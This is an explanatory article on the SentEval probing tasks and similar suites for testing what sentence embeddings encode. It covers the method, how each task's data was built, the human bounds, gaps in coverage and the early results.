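# SentEval and other suites of linguistic probing tasks: how they work, what their scores show, and the case for broader coverage

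## What a linguistic probing suite is

A linguistic probing suite is a collection of labelled sentences for finding out what information a language model's internal vectors carry. Each label records one property of its sentence, such as its number of words or the tense of its main verb. A researcher runs the sentences through the model, collects the vectors it produces, and trains a small classifier to recover the labels from the vectors alone. High accuracy on new sentences is evidence that the vectors carry information that correlates with the property.

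Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues introduced the best-known suite, ten tasks for English now called SentEval, in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018). Researchers still use these tasks. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) used eight of them to compare a new sentence encoder with older ones and with vectors from Llama, Meta's family of language models. It left out the other two because half their sentences are deliberately damaged, which could have caused errors in its parser.

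### From a sentence to a vector

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a sentence. A sentence of three words and a sentence of thirty both become, say, 300 numbers, so any standard classifier can take either as input. The simplest way to make one is to average the sentence's word vectors, which programs such as word2vec learn from large amounts of text. Averaging discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same embedding.

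The other recipe uses an encoder, a neural network that turns the sentence into a vector. Around 2016 the usual choice was an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates a running state. Researchers trained it together with a second network, the decoder, which translated or reproduced the sentence from the vector. They then discarded the decoder and kept the encoder as a general-purpose way to make embeddings. Current language models compute a separate vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), so the researcher has to choose how to get a single vector for the sentence. Of two recent studies that ran SentEval tasks, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) averaged the vectors of all the tokens, while *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) used the vector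 of the last token.

In 2018 many researchers hoped for a universal embedding that could be trained once and used for every task. The computer scientist Raymond Mooney had already used expletives to mock the idea of cramming the meaning of a sentence into a single vector, and the title of the 2018 paper borrows his wording.

Researchers commonly judge an embedding by its performance on downstream tasks, which are application-like problems such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence contradicts another. A light classifier takes the embedding as input, and its accuracy is the embedding's score. For some tasks, researchers use no classifier and instead compare two sentence vectors directly, checking whether close vectors correspond to pairs that people rate as similar. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the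 Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of such tasks widely used today, works in the same two ways.

That grade measures how useful an embedding is, not what it contains, because a complex task usually has more than one route to the right answer. Conneau and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly classifies "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but it doesn't need to" as subjective. The system might have relied on the word "movie", the two negations, or the contrast between the clauses, and it's hard to say how even a human reader decides. Some routes are very simple. In the SICK dataset, a system must judge whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair has a sentence about a man sitting on a chair and rubbing his eyes, and another that denies there is any such man. The word "no" is almost enough to determine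 the answer, and Lai and Hockenmaier showed in 2014 that just checking for negation words yields good accuracy on SICK. An embedding could therefore score fairly well on SICK while holding little information about how either sentence fits together.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues had already called such comparisons "very coarse-grained" in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016). The 2018 results supported this view. Encoders trained to judge entailment did best on downstream tasks, but encoders trained to translate captured more of the linguistic properties tested.

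### One sentence through the procedure

Conneau and colleagues used the sentence "The hobbits waited patiently" on a slide when presenting their work. For a task about tense, its label is "past" because its main verb, "waited", is in the past tense.

The model takes the sentence as input and outputs a vector, h. Its weights are frozen, so it is not trained to recognise tense. The researcher repeats this for 100,000 training sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present, and pairs each vector with its tense label. The remaining steps use only these pairs, not the sentences.

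Next comes the probe, the small classifier. The simplest version is logistic regression, which has one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant b:

probability of "past" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts the weights until the probability is high for the past-tense vectors and low for the present-tense ones. Geometrically, this fits a flat boundary meant to separate past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. For most of their main results, Conneau and colleagues used a slightly richer probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 to 200 units, which can produce a curved boundary. They chose the layer's size using a separate set of 10,000 sentences.

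The last step tests the probe on the vectors of another 10,000 sentences. Its score is the share it labels correctly, and guessing gets 50%. The probe reached 89.5% with vectors from one of the encoders trained to translate English into French.

In the 2018 datasets, no verb form that decides the label in training does so again in the test. This precaution is important because if "waited" were the main verb in both training and test sentences, the probe could learn a list of past-tense verbs and look for traces of them in the vector. With the precaution, the probe has to classify "waited" using something that vectors of past-tense sentences have in common.

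In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the procedure more formally. A model f turns an input x into a representation f_l(x) at layer l, and a probe g maps that representation to a property z. The score depends on the model, its training data, the probe, and the probing dataset. A different probe or set of sentences can therefore change what people call "the model's score" on tense, even if the model stays the same.

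Conneau and colleagues took a probe's success at predicting tense to mean that the encoder stores "readable tense information" in its embeddings. Adi and colleagues reasoned that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode it, or not in a useful way. Success is stronger evidence than failure, which may only mean that the probe was too simple or had too few examples. Belinkov complains that the literature switches between words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them. He also raises a larger problem, which is that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a high score does not show whether the model itself uses the information about tense.

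A linguistic probing task differs from a downstream task in its label, which isolates one property of the sentence. Both use the same method, which causes some confusion over terms. For example, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses "linear probing" for logistic regression on 24 MTEB classification tasks, all of them downstream tasks.

### Behavioural tests and competence

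A behavioural test can also examine a model's grasp of tense, without access to the vectors and without training anything. It uses the model's outputs or the probabilities that the model assigns. The test usually consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, one acceptable and one not, such as "Yesterday the hobbits waited patiently" and "Tomorrow the hobbits waited patiently". A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole string. The model passes if the "yesterday" sentence is more probable.

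Pairs are necessary because a sentence's probability depends on more than its grammaticality. A correct sentence about hobbits may be less probable than an ungrammatical string of everyday words, because few people write about hobbits. Within a pair, the topic and most of the words are the same, so their effect largely cancels out. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) developed this reasoning into a theory in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* and tested it on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the theory predicted, the probabilities of the two strings in a pair are correlated, and the differences within pairs correlate with differences in human judgements. Probability does poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical strings that aren't paired. The best-known English collection of minimal pairs is BLiMP.

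A probe and a minimal-pair test can give different results for the same model. A probe may easily recover tense from the model's vectors even though its predictions don't reflect tense, or the predictions may reflect tense even though the probe fails to find it. Minimal-pair tests also require a model that assigns probabilities to strings. An encoder that outputs only a vector doesn't do this, and neither does an average of word vectors, but a researcher can probe both.

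Papers on probing often describe their subject as linguistic competence. The term comes from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), which distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, the use of language in actual situations. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it reflects knowledge only indirectly. Linguists have to infer from it the system of rules that the speaker has mastered, including rules the speaker could never state.

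The distinction between competence and performance appeals to people who study models because outputs look like performance, and internal vectors look like a place to find the knowledge behind it. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) describes Holmes, a much larger probing suite from 2024, as a framework for assessing competence in English through internal representations. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, argues in a footnote that evaluations should refer to functionality instead of competence, since language models are built as next-token predictors. It still uses "competence" in its survey of earlier work because that is the usual term.

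The analogy is imperfect. Competence in Chomsky's sense is a system of rules that a speaker uses and that covers an unlimited range of sentences, while a probe's score shows only that one label can be recovered from the vectors of one collection of sentences. Inferring competence from that score takes further evidence, above all that the model uses the information.

### Where the ten tasks came from

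According to Belinkov, the earliest studies of this kind date from 2015 and examined vectors for single words. Shi, Padhi and Knight studied machine translation in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016). Some older translation systems had syntax built in, but the new neural ones received plain sentences and learned everything from examples, so it was unclear how much grammar they picked up. The researchers trained classifiers on the encoder's hidden states to predict grammatical properties of the source sentence. Two of their tasks, predicting the tense of the main verb and the sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree, reappear in the 2018 suite. Their training sets were much smaller than the suite's, and Conneau and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers had kept verbs in the training data out of the test data.

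Adi and colleagues tested for more basic properties: a sentence's length, the words it contains and their order. They compared averaged word vectors with vectors from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input, using 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia. For length, the probe had to choose among eight ranges, and always choosing the most common one would have scored 20.1%. The probe scored 82% to 87% on the LSTM vectors once they had enough dimensions, and 45% to 65% on the averages. The result for the averages was surprising, because dividing by the number of words should remove any trace of length.

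The explanation is that the average of a sentence's word vectors tends to lie closer to zero as the sentence gets longer. If the numbers in word vectors scatter around zero with variance σ², independently from word to word, the average of n such vectors has variance σ²/n, and its norm (its distance from zero) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A twenty-word sentence therefore gets a vector about half as far from zero as a five-word sentence does. When Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, accuracy at predicting length barely fell.

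In the word-order task, the probe was given the sentence vector and two words from the sentence, and had to predict which came first. Averaging discards word order, yet the probe got 70% right with averaged vectors, against 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the sentence vector and left only the two words, accuracy dropped by about three points. Most of the 70% therefore came from regularities of English, in which some words tend to precede others. Without this control, the score would have suggested that averaged vectors encode word order. The best LSTM vectors reached 91%, and accuracy fell much more when they were removed.

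Adi and colleagues said that their tasks covered only surface properties of a sentence and left syntax and meaning to others. Two of their three tasks also required word vectors as input alongside the sentence vector, which makes it harder to tell what the sentence vector alone contains.

The SentEval software began separately, as a tool that Conneau, Kiela and three co-authors built to automate the twelve downstream evaluations in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017). Conneau and Kiela then released it to other researchers in *SentEval* (2018). Until then, every group had its own pipeline, and because the datasets were often small, minor differences in set-up could change the results. SentEval standardized the datasets and classifier settings. Users only had to write one function that takes a batch of sentences and returns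 their vectors.

The March 2018 version of SentEval contained no probing tasks. Ten were added within weeks, and Conneau and colleagues presented them that July at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in Melbourne. Two test surface properties of a sentence: its length (SentLen) and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains (WC). Three test syntax: whether two neighbouring words have been swapped (BShift), the depth of the parse tree (TreeDepth) and the top-level sequence of phrases (TopConst). The other five count as semantic, though Conneau and colleagues admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. They test the tense of the main verb (Tense), whether its subject and object are singular or plural (SubjNum and ObjNum), whether a noun or verb has been replaced (SOMO) and whether two clauses have been reversed (CoordInv). Every task takes only a single sentence vector as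 input.

"SentEval" can refer to either of two sets of tasks. Facebook Research's *SentEval* code repository lists 17 downstream tasks and ten probing tasks. Someone writing about embeddings for search or sentiment may mean the downstream tasks, whereas *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* uses "the SentEval dataset" for the probing tasks alone. It is safer to say "the SentEval toolkit" for the software and "the SentEval probing tasks" for the ten datasets.

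Conneau and colleagues claimed three advantages for probing tasks over downstream ones. One is that a probing task involves a simple question, so its result should be easier to interpret. This is true of the label, since the meaning of "past tense" is less open to dispute than that of "subjective". It is less true of how the probe arrives at the label, as the results on sentence length and vector norms had already shown.

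Simple tasks also make it easier to control for biases. The Tense task, for example, uses different main-verb forms in its training and test sets. An equally clean control would be hard to build for film reviews. Even in Tense the control is incomplete, because other verbs in the sentence usually share the main verb's tense and can still serve as clues.

The third advantage is that probing tasks do not depend on the model's architecture, because they need only a vector for each sentence. Earlier methods often depended on one kind of network, for instance by studying what individual units respond to. This advantage has held up best. The 2018 experiments tested recurrent and convolutional networks, and the same datasets are now used to test language models with an architecture that those experiments did not include.

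## How the ten SentEval tasks are built

Conneau and colleagues set four criteria for their tasks. The probe had to require only a single sentence embedding as input. Large training sets had to be feasible, because a property might be encoded in a form that only a probe with many parameters can extract. The data had to control for nuisance variables, such as sentence length or telltale words, that can correlate with a label and let the probe guess it. Finally, the properties had to be linguistically interesting, which the researchers considered the most important criterion.

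Each of the ten tasks has 100,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test sentences, which makes 1.2 million labels in all. That is far too many to write by hand, so a program had to produce them by counting words, reading the output of a parser, or altering a sentence and recording the change. As a result, the data includes the program's mistakes.

All the sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus, a large collection of books, mostly fiction. They are 5 to 28 words long, and the count seems to include punctuation, since "The hobbits waited patiently" has five only if its full stop counts. The Stanford Parser, a program that analyses sentence grammar, supplied each word's part of speech, the way words group into phrases, and the links between a verb and its subject or object.

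### Labels from counting words

In SentLen, the probe predicts which of six length ranges a sentence falls in. Conneau and colleagues give the example of a sentence beginning "She had not come all this way", which has 21 words and an exclamation mark and is labeled "21-25".

In WC (word content), the probe predicts which of 1,000 words the sentence contains. Conneau and colleagues took the words ranked between 2,000 and 3,000 by frequency in the corpus and kept only sentences containing exactly one of them. "Helen took a pen from her purse and wrote something on her cocktail napkin" has the label "wrote". The list of possible answers is fixed, so the probe doesn't need the extra word vector that Adi and colleagues gave theirs.

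The drawback is that each word gets few examples, about 100 training sentences if the words are equally common. In *A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects*, Sahak, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) cut the SentEval datasets to a tenth of their size and left out WC because that was too little data for 1,000 classes.

### Labels from the parser

A parse tree groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, up to a single node called the root. In TreeDepth, the probe predicts the number of levels on the longest path from the root down to a word. Conneau and colleagues give an example sentence with 22 tokens (17 words and five punctuation marks) and a depth of only 5. The table splits this sentence into the pieces directly below the sentence node, following a standard analysis, with each comma attached to the piece before it.

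| Piece of the sentence | Tokens | Path to its deepest word | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But" | 1 | root, sentence, word | 3 |
| "right now," | 3 | root, sentence, adverb phrase, word | 4 |
| "for the time being," | 5 | root, sentence, prepositional phrase, noun phrase, word | 5 |
| "my past, my fears, and my thoughts" | 9 | root, sentence, whole subject, one noun phrase, word | 5 |
| "were my business" | 3 | root, sentence, verb phrase, noun phrase, word | 5 |
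| "." | 1 | root, sentence, full stop | 3 |

The label is the largest number in the last column. The sentence is long because it sets phrases side by side, which adds words without adding levels. Nesting clauses adds many levels with few words. In the six-word sentence "I think he knows she left", each embedded clause adds three levels (one for the subordinate clause, one for the sentence inside it and one for that sentence's verb phrase), and the word "left" is at depth 10.

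Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a probe could do well on TreeDepth by guessing the depth from the length. Conneau and colleagues removed this correlation with what they call "a structured sampling procedure". They don't describe the procedure, but *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (2019), which adapted the tasks to other languages, used a simpler replacement. It takes the same number of trees of each depth from every length range, so the range doesn't help predict the depth. The original procedure seems to have worked, since a linear classifier that received only the sentence's length scored 18.1% on TreeDepth, compared with 17.9% for always choosing the most common depth.

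In TopConst, a sentence's label is the sequence of phrases in the layer of the tree just below the sentence node. "Slowly he lowered his head toward mine" has the label ADVP_NP_VP_., which stands for an adverb phrase ("slowly"), a noun phrase ("he"), a verb phrase ("lowered his head toward mine") and the full stop. Each of the 19 most common sequences is its own class, and all the others form a twentieth.

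The controls in TopConst are weaker. Sentence length alone gives 9.3% accuracy, against 5.0% for guessing. Some classes can also be recognised by particular words. For example, any sentence labelled WHNP_SQ_., a type of question, must contain a word such as "how" or "what". A probe can therefore gain some accuracy by detecting question words, without any information about how the phrases fit together.

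The label in Tense is either past or present, depending on the parser's tag for the main verb. Two tags mark present-tense forms ("wait" and "waits") and one marks past-tense forms ("waited"). A main clause with "will" has none of these tags on its verbs, so the rule has no label for it.

SubjNum labels each sentence by whether the subject of its main clause is singular (NN) or plural (NNS), and ObjNum does the same for the direct object. "The hobbits waited patiently" is NNS for its subject, and "Helen took a pen from her purse" would be NN for its object. NN and NNS are the parser's tags for common nouns. Pronouns and names have different tags, which suggests that sentences with subjects like "she" or "Helen" are not in the SubjNum data.

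Both tasks use the control described earlier for Tense. If "hobbits" is the subject of a SubjNum training sentence, no test sentence has "hobbits" as its subject.

As with tense, the rest of the sentence still gives clues to number, because the nouns in a sentence are often all singular or all plural. Conneau and colleagues found that the correct label matched the majority value for the whole sentence in 95.2% of test sentences for Tense, 78.7% for ObjNum and 75.9% for SubjNum. A probe that detects whether most verbs in the sentence are in the past tense can therefore label nearly all of the Tense data correctly without identifying the main verb. The two number tasks are better at showing whether a probe has identified the right noun, because the majority value differs from the label in more than a fifth of their sentences.

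The control also works only on whole words. It keeps "waited" from deciding the label in both training and test sentences, but the ending "-ed" still appears in both. This matters more for current language models, which often split words into pieces. In *RuSentEval*, Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues (2021) trained simple classifiers on counts of character sequences and word pieces, without a language model. The classifiers did well on most of the tense, number and similar tasks in both Russian and English, and the researchers concluded that features smaller than a word are enough to solve them.

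### Labels from altered sentences

In the last three tasks, a program alters about half of the sentences, and the probe predicts whether a sentence was altered. Because the program makes the changes, the labels are always correct about which sentences were altered, but an altered sentence may still be good English.

BShift, or bigram shift, swaps two neighbouring words chosen at random. "What are you doing out there?" becomes "What you are doing out there?", and "This was new information" becomes "This new was information". The swap often creates a pair of words that rarely occur together, and Conneau and colleagues did not control for this. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs scored 63.8%, against 50% for guessing. Probes may therefore solve BShift partly by detecting rare word pairs rather than grammatical errors.

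SOMO, the semantic odd man out, replaces one noun or verb with another word of the same part of speech. One altered sentence ends "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". Here the researchers did control for rare word pairs. The pairs that the replacement forms with the word before it and the word after it must each be about as frequent in the corpus, on a logarithmic scale, as the pairs they replace. In the example, "a spoonful" has to be about as common as "a ploy". A probe therefore can't detect the change just from an unusual pair and needs some information about what makes sense in the sentence. No sentence appears in both its original and altered form, and no replacement appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

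In the check on this control, classifiers that used counts of words, or of words and word pairs, scored 38.0% and 39.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Conneau and colleagues took this as confirmation that word pairs don't reveal the replacement. But reversing the two classifiers' answers would give scores of 60% or more, so the counts do carry some information. The rule about replacements probably explains the low scores. During training, the classifier learns to associate certain words with altered sentences. The replacements in the test sentences are all different words, so the classifier is slightly more likely to call a sentence intact if it has been altered. The bias doesn't inflate scores, because a probe that relies on memorised replacements does worse than one that ignores them.

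CoordInv, or coordination inversion, uses sentences made of two coordinate clauses and reverses the clauses in half of them. One of the original sentences is "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one". The altered version starts with the clause about feeling and puts the clause about memories after "but". Both versions are grammatical, but the second is odd because "each one" comes before anything it could refer to, and the concession follows the point it should lead up to. Conneau and colleagues balanced the lengths of the clauses because, if writers tended to put the longer clause last, a probe could detect many reversed sentences by comparing lengths. As in SOMO, no sentence appears in both versions.

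### Surface, syntactic and semantic tasks

Conneau and colleagues sort the tasks by the kind of information needed to solve them. The surface tasks, SentLen and WC, require only looking at the words. The syntactic tasks, BShift, TreeDepth and TopConst, depend on word order and structure. The researchers argue that anyone who understands a sentence must work out something like its tree depth, though they don't assume that people know the depth itself. They also cite evidence that the brain tracks something similar. The semantic tasks depend on structure too, but also require some understanding of what the sentence is about.

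SOMO and CoordInv fit this last description well. Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum are harder to place, because linguists normally count tense and number as grammatical features. Conneau and colleagues had in mind models that treat every word as an indivisible unit. Such a model can't detect the "-ed" in "waited" or the "-s" in "hobbits", so it has to rely on what the sentence denotes, for example that the event took place in the past. The argument is weaker for models that process pieces of words, and Conneau and colleagues themselves called the line between syntactic and semantic tasks somewhat arbitrary. Mikhailov and colleagues, who kept the three groups for their Russian tasks, described the boundaries between all of them as "relatively blurred".

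The labels alone therefore support few conclusions. If a model scores better on the five "semantic" tasks than on the three "syntactic" ones, the difference may come from Tense and the number tasks, which have two classes each and many clues in the surrounding words.

### How the human bounds were set

For each task, Conneau and colleagues estimated a human bound, the best accuracy one could reasonably expect. The table shows these bounds next to two scores for guessing, one calculated as if all classes were the same size and one that the researchers report for always choosing the most common class.

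| Task | Classes in the paper | Guessing, equal classes (%) | Guessing, as reported (%) | Human bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 6 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 100 |
| WC | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| TreeDepth | 8 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 84.0 |
| TopConst | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 84.0 |
| BShift | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 98.0 |
| Tense | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| SubjNum | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 |
| ObjNum | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 86.5 |
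| SOMO | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 81.2 |
| CoordInv | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 85.0 |

The 100% figure for the surface tasks is a safe assumption, because a patient person could count the words or find the right one on the list.

For the five tasks based on the parser, one author with linguistic training checked the annotation of 200 random test sentences per task. The human bound is the share the parser got right. For TreeDepth, this was 168 of 200, or 84%. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be five points higher or lower, so the differences between these five bounds mean little.

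For BShift, SOMO and CoordInv, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to judge whether sentences were acceptable. They collected at least ten judgements for each of 1,000 test sentences per task. To exclude careless workers, two of the researchers first judged 200 sentences per task without seeing the answers, and the sentences they agreed on served as controls. The researchers kept only workers who had rated at least ten controls with at least 90% accuracy, and took the majority vote among them as the human answer.

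This filter removed most of the judgements for the two harder tasks, leaving an average of 2.5 per sentence for SOMO and 2.9 for CoordInv, compared with 12 for BShift. A majority vote among two or three people does little to cancel out individual mistakes, so a larger panel might have done better than 81.2% on SOMO.

People also lost points on SOMO because some replacements make sense. The program changed "cork" to "onion" in a sentence about a man who pulls something large and round out of an opening, and "undermine" to "reunite" in "I didn't come here to undermine you". Anyone who reasonably accepts these sentences is marked wrong. In a preliminary comparison, people judged 62% of the sentences to be intact, when only 48% were.

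A probe can exceed these figures, which the researchers call upper bounds, because its score measures agreement with the dataset's labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose the parser mislabels 15 of every 100 sentences in Tense. A person who labeled every sentence correctly would score 85%, while a probe that reproduced the parser's mistakes would score 100%. Parsers tend to make the same mistakes in similar sentences, so a probe has a good chance of learning those mistakes from 100,000 training labels.

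Conneau and colleagues saw this happen with an encoder trained to produce the Stanford Parser's trees. It beat the human bound on most of the parser-based tasks, and they concluded that it had learned to copy the parser's errors. The translation encoder mentioned earlier had no such training, but it also beat the bound on Tense, scoring 89.5% against 85%. Its vectors may help to predict some of the parser's errors, or the bound may be a few points too low because it was estimated from only 200 sentences.

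A probe could also exceed the bounds for the altered sentences, but for a different reason. The workers judged whether a sentence was acceptable, while the probe predicts whether a program has changed it, and it could do so from statistical traces that no reader would notice or care about. A score above 81.2% on SOMO therefore would not show that a model judges plausibility better than people do.

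### Class sizes and length ranges

Three tasks in the table above are exceptions to Conneau and colleagues' statement that every dataset has the same number of sentences in each class. If SentLen's six classes were equal in size, always choosing the same one would score 16.7%, but the reported figure is 20.0%. The reported figure is 17.9% for TreeDepth, where equal classes would give 12.5%, and 0.5% for WC, where they would give 0.1%.

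The released data partly explain the discrepancies. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, hosts a loading script for the ten tasks. The script lists seven depths for TreeDepth (5 to 11), while the paper has eight (5 to 12). Seven equal classes would still give only 14.3%, so the classes must differ in size, with the largest holding nearly 1,800 of the 10,000 test sentences.

The 0.5% baseline for WC may be left over from an earlier version. A comment in the toolkit's code, preserved in the copy that Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022) distribute with *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer*, gives the number of target words as 200, although the same script lists about a thousand, in line with the paper. With 200 equal classes, guessing would score exactly 0.5%. The classifier that received only the sentence's length scored 0.2% on WC, which is below the 0.5% expected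 from guessing among 200 words but above the 0.1% expected among 1,000. This suggests that the researchers ran their experiments on 1,000 words and didn't update the baseline. The 20.0% for SentLen would likewise fit five equal classes, but no comment in the code supports that explanation.

The ranges in SentLen have a similar problem. Conneau and colleagues describe them as equally wide, and the 24 lengths from 5 to 28 would divide evenly into six ranges of four. But Sahak and colleagues list the actual ranges as 5–8, 9–12, 13–16, 17–20, 21–25 and 26–28, so the fifth covers five lengths and the last only three. The label "21-25" on the original researchers' slide matches this list.

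None of this affects comparisons between models, since all of them are tested on the same sentences, but it matters when judging how far a score is above chance. A probe that scores 30% on TreeDepth is 12 points above the reported baseline. With eight equal classes, it would be 17.5 points above. It is safest to calculate the baseline from the data instead of the number of classes.

### What the ten tasks leave out

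Conneau and colleagues thought their tasks were "reasonably representative of different linguistic domains", but they did not claim the set was exhaustive and expected others to extend it. *Holmes*, for comparison, has more than 200 datasets.

The largest gap is in semantic roles, or who did what to whom. "The dog bit the man yesterday" and "The man bit the dog yesterday" have the same length, words, tree and tense. Both have a singular subject and a singular object, and neither has been altered, so all ten tasks would give them the same labels. An embedding could therefore support perfect scores on the suite without encoding who bit whom.

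The tasks also leave out coreference, which is when words refer to the same thing. No task tests whether "she" in "Helen told Anna that she had won" refers to Helen or Anna. Both gaps exist partly because each probe must take one sentence vector and return one label, while a role or a reference belongs to particular words in the sentence. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) tests for both by giving the probe the vectors of selected stretches of text, such as a verb and one of its arguments.

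Negation and quantifiers would fit the suite's format more easily, but no task covers them. The number tasks distinguish "guest" from "guests" but not "every guest" from "no guest". The omission of negation is notable because Conneau and colleagues themselves pointed out how much a simple check for negation words achieves on the SICK dataset. A probing task could have tested whether an embedding also records which part of the sentence is negated.

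The researchers seem to have considered at least one more task. The toolkit's code contains the comment "TODO: Voice?" after the syntactic tasks, presumably referring to active and passive sentences. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) later added a voice task, along with tasks on subject-verb agreement and subject-verb distance.

The suite barely tests discourse, the way sentences connect to form a text. CoordInv comes closest, but it covers only two clauses within one sentence. Every example is a single sentence taken out of context, so the suite can't test whether a model's vectors reflect the preceding text.

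All ten tasks are in English, and the programs that generate their data depend on English grammar. Conneau and colleagues expected other languages to be relatively easy to add because the data is generated by programs. But Mikhailov and colleagues found Russian versions of BShift with sentences labelled as damaged even though the word order was still acceptable after the swap.

Taking sentences from books limits the suite to one kind of writing. The word list for WC includes "werewolf", "fangs", "dagger", "moaned" and dozens of first names, but little of the vocabulary of news, science or law. Genre affects grammar as well as vocabulary. *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe*, which took its sentences from Wikipedia, left out TopConst because those sentences varied far less in structure than the ones in the books.

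## What the first scores showed

Conneau and colleagues tested three encoder architectures. Two are LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions (BiLSTMs) and produce a list of numbers, called a state, for each word. To reduce these states to one embedding, BiLSTM-last keeps only the final state, while BiLSTM-max keeps the highest value across all words at each position in the list, which is called max-pooling. The third, Gated ConvNet, computes its values from short windows of neighbouring words and then max-pools them.

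The researchers trained each architecture separately on seven tasks. Three were translation from English into French, German or Finnish. The other four were reproducing the input sentence (an autoencoder), writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence in a book (SkipThought), and judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. They also tested each architecture untrained, with random weights, for a total of 24 encoders. All 24 take the same ready-made word vectors as input, from a program called fastText.

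The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the BiLSTM-max encoders and two baselines. "Word counts" is a simple classifier based only on which words occur in the sentence, and "average" is the mean of the fastText vectors. The other scores come from the probe with one hidden layer, except in WC, where logistic regression did better.

| Task | Word counts | Average | Untrained | Translation (French) | Parse trees | Entailment | Human bound |
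|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 22.7 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 71.7 | 100 |
| WC | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 87.3 | 100 |
| TreeDepth | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 41.6 | 84.0 |
| TopConst | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 70.5 | 84.0 |
| BShift | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 65.1 | 98.0 |
| Tense | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.0 |
| SubjNum | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 80.7 | 88.0 |
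| ObjNum | 64.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 80.3 | 86.5 |
| SOMO | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 81.2 |
| CoordInv | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 85.0 |

Architecture affected probing scores even when encoders were about equally good at the task they had been trained on. The three French translation systems had similar BLEU scores (27.3, 27.0 and 25.9), which measure overlap with a human translation. On SOMO, however, BiLSTM-last scored 52.0%, BiLSTM-max 73.2% and Gated ConvNet 66.1%.

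An embedding can contain information about a sentence's words and still score low on WC. An autoencoder has to keep the words in some form because its decoder must reproduce them. Yet the BiLSTM-max autoencoder scored only 17.5% on WC, while the same network with random weights scored 88.8%. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder stores the words in a complex way that the probe can't easily read.

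### What an average of word vectors can do

The average of a sentence's word vectors ignores word order, but it scored 89.1% on Tense, 82.1% on SubjNum and 79.8% on ObjNum. Its Tense score was within half a point of the translation encoder's. The answer in each task depends on one particular word (the main verb, its subject or its object), and an average doesn't record which word that is.

Conneau and colleagues explain these scores by the redundancy described earlier: the other verbs and nouns in a sentence tend to share the target word's tense or number. A simple probe on an average can exploit this directly. If the word vectors are v₁ to vₙ and their average is h, the score that logistic regression computes is

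w·h + b = (w·v₁ + w·v₂ + … + w·vₙ)/n + b

Each word adds its own w·v to the total. Suppose training finds weights that make w·v positive for past-tense verbs, negative for present-tense verbs and close to zero for everything else. The total is then positive when past-tense verbs outnumber present-tense ones. The probe doesn't need a hidden layer for this, and logistic regression on the averages did almost as well, at 87.8% on Tense.

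Voting also explains why the average scored higher than the word counts, which reached only 77.7%. The main-verb forms in the test set never appear as main verbs in training, so the counts have to rely mostly on other verbs. The past-tense verbs that helped most included "sensed", "lied" and "announced". Word vectors encode tense similarly across verbs, so the vector for "waited" can count as a vote for "past" even if the probe never saw it as a main verb.

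A rule that always guesses the majority value for the sentence is correct exactly when the label matches that value. Its accuracy is therefore the share of matching sentences given earlier:

| Task | Majority rule (%) | Average (%) | Translation encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 95.2 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| SubjNum | 75.9 | 82.1 | 90.3 |
| ObjNum | 78.7 | 79.8 | 89.1 |

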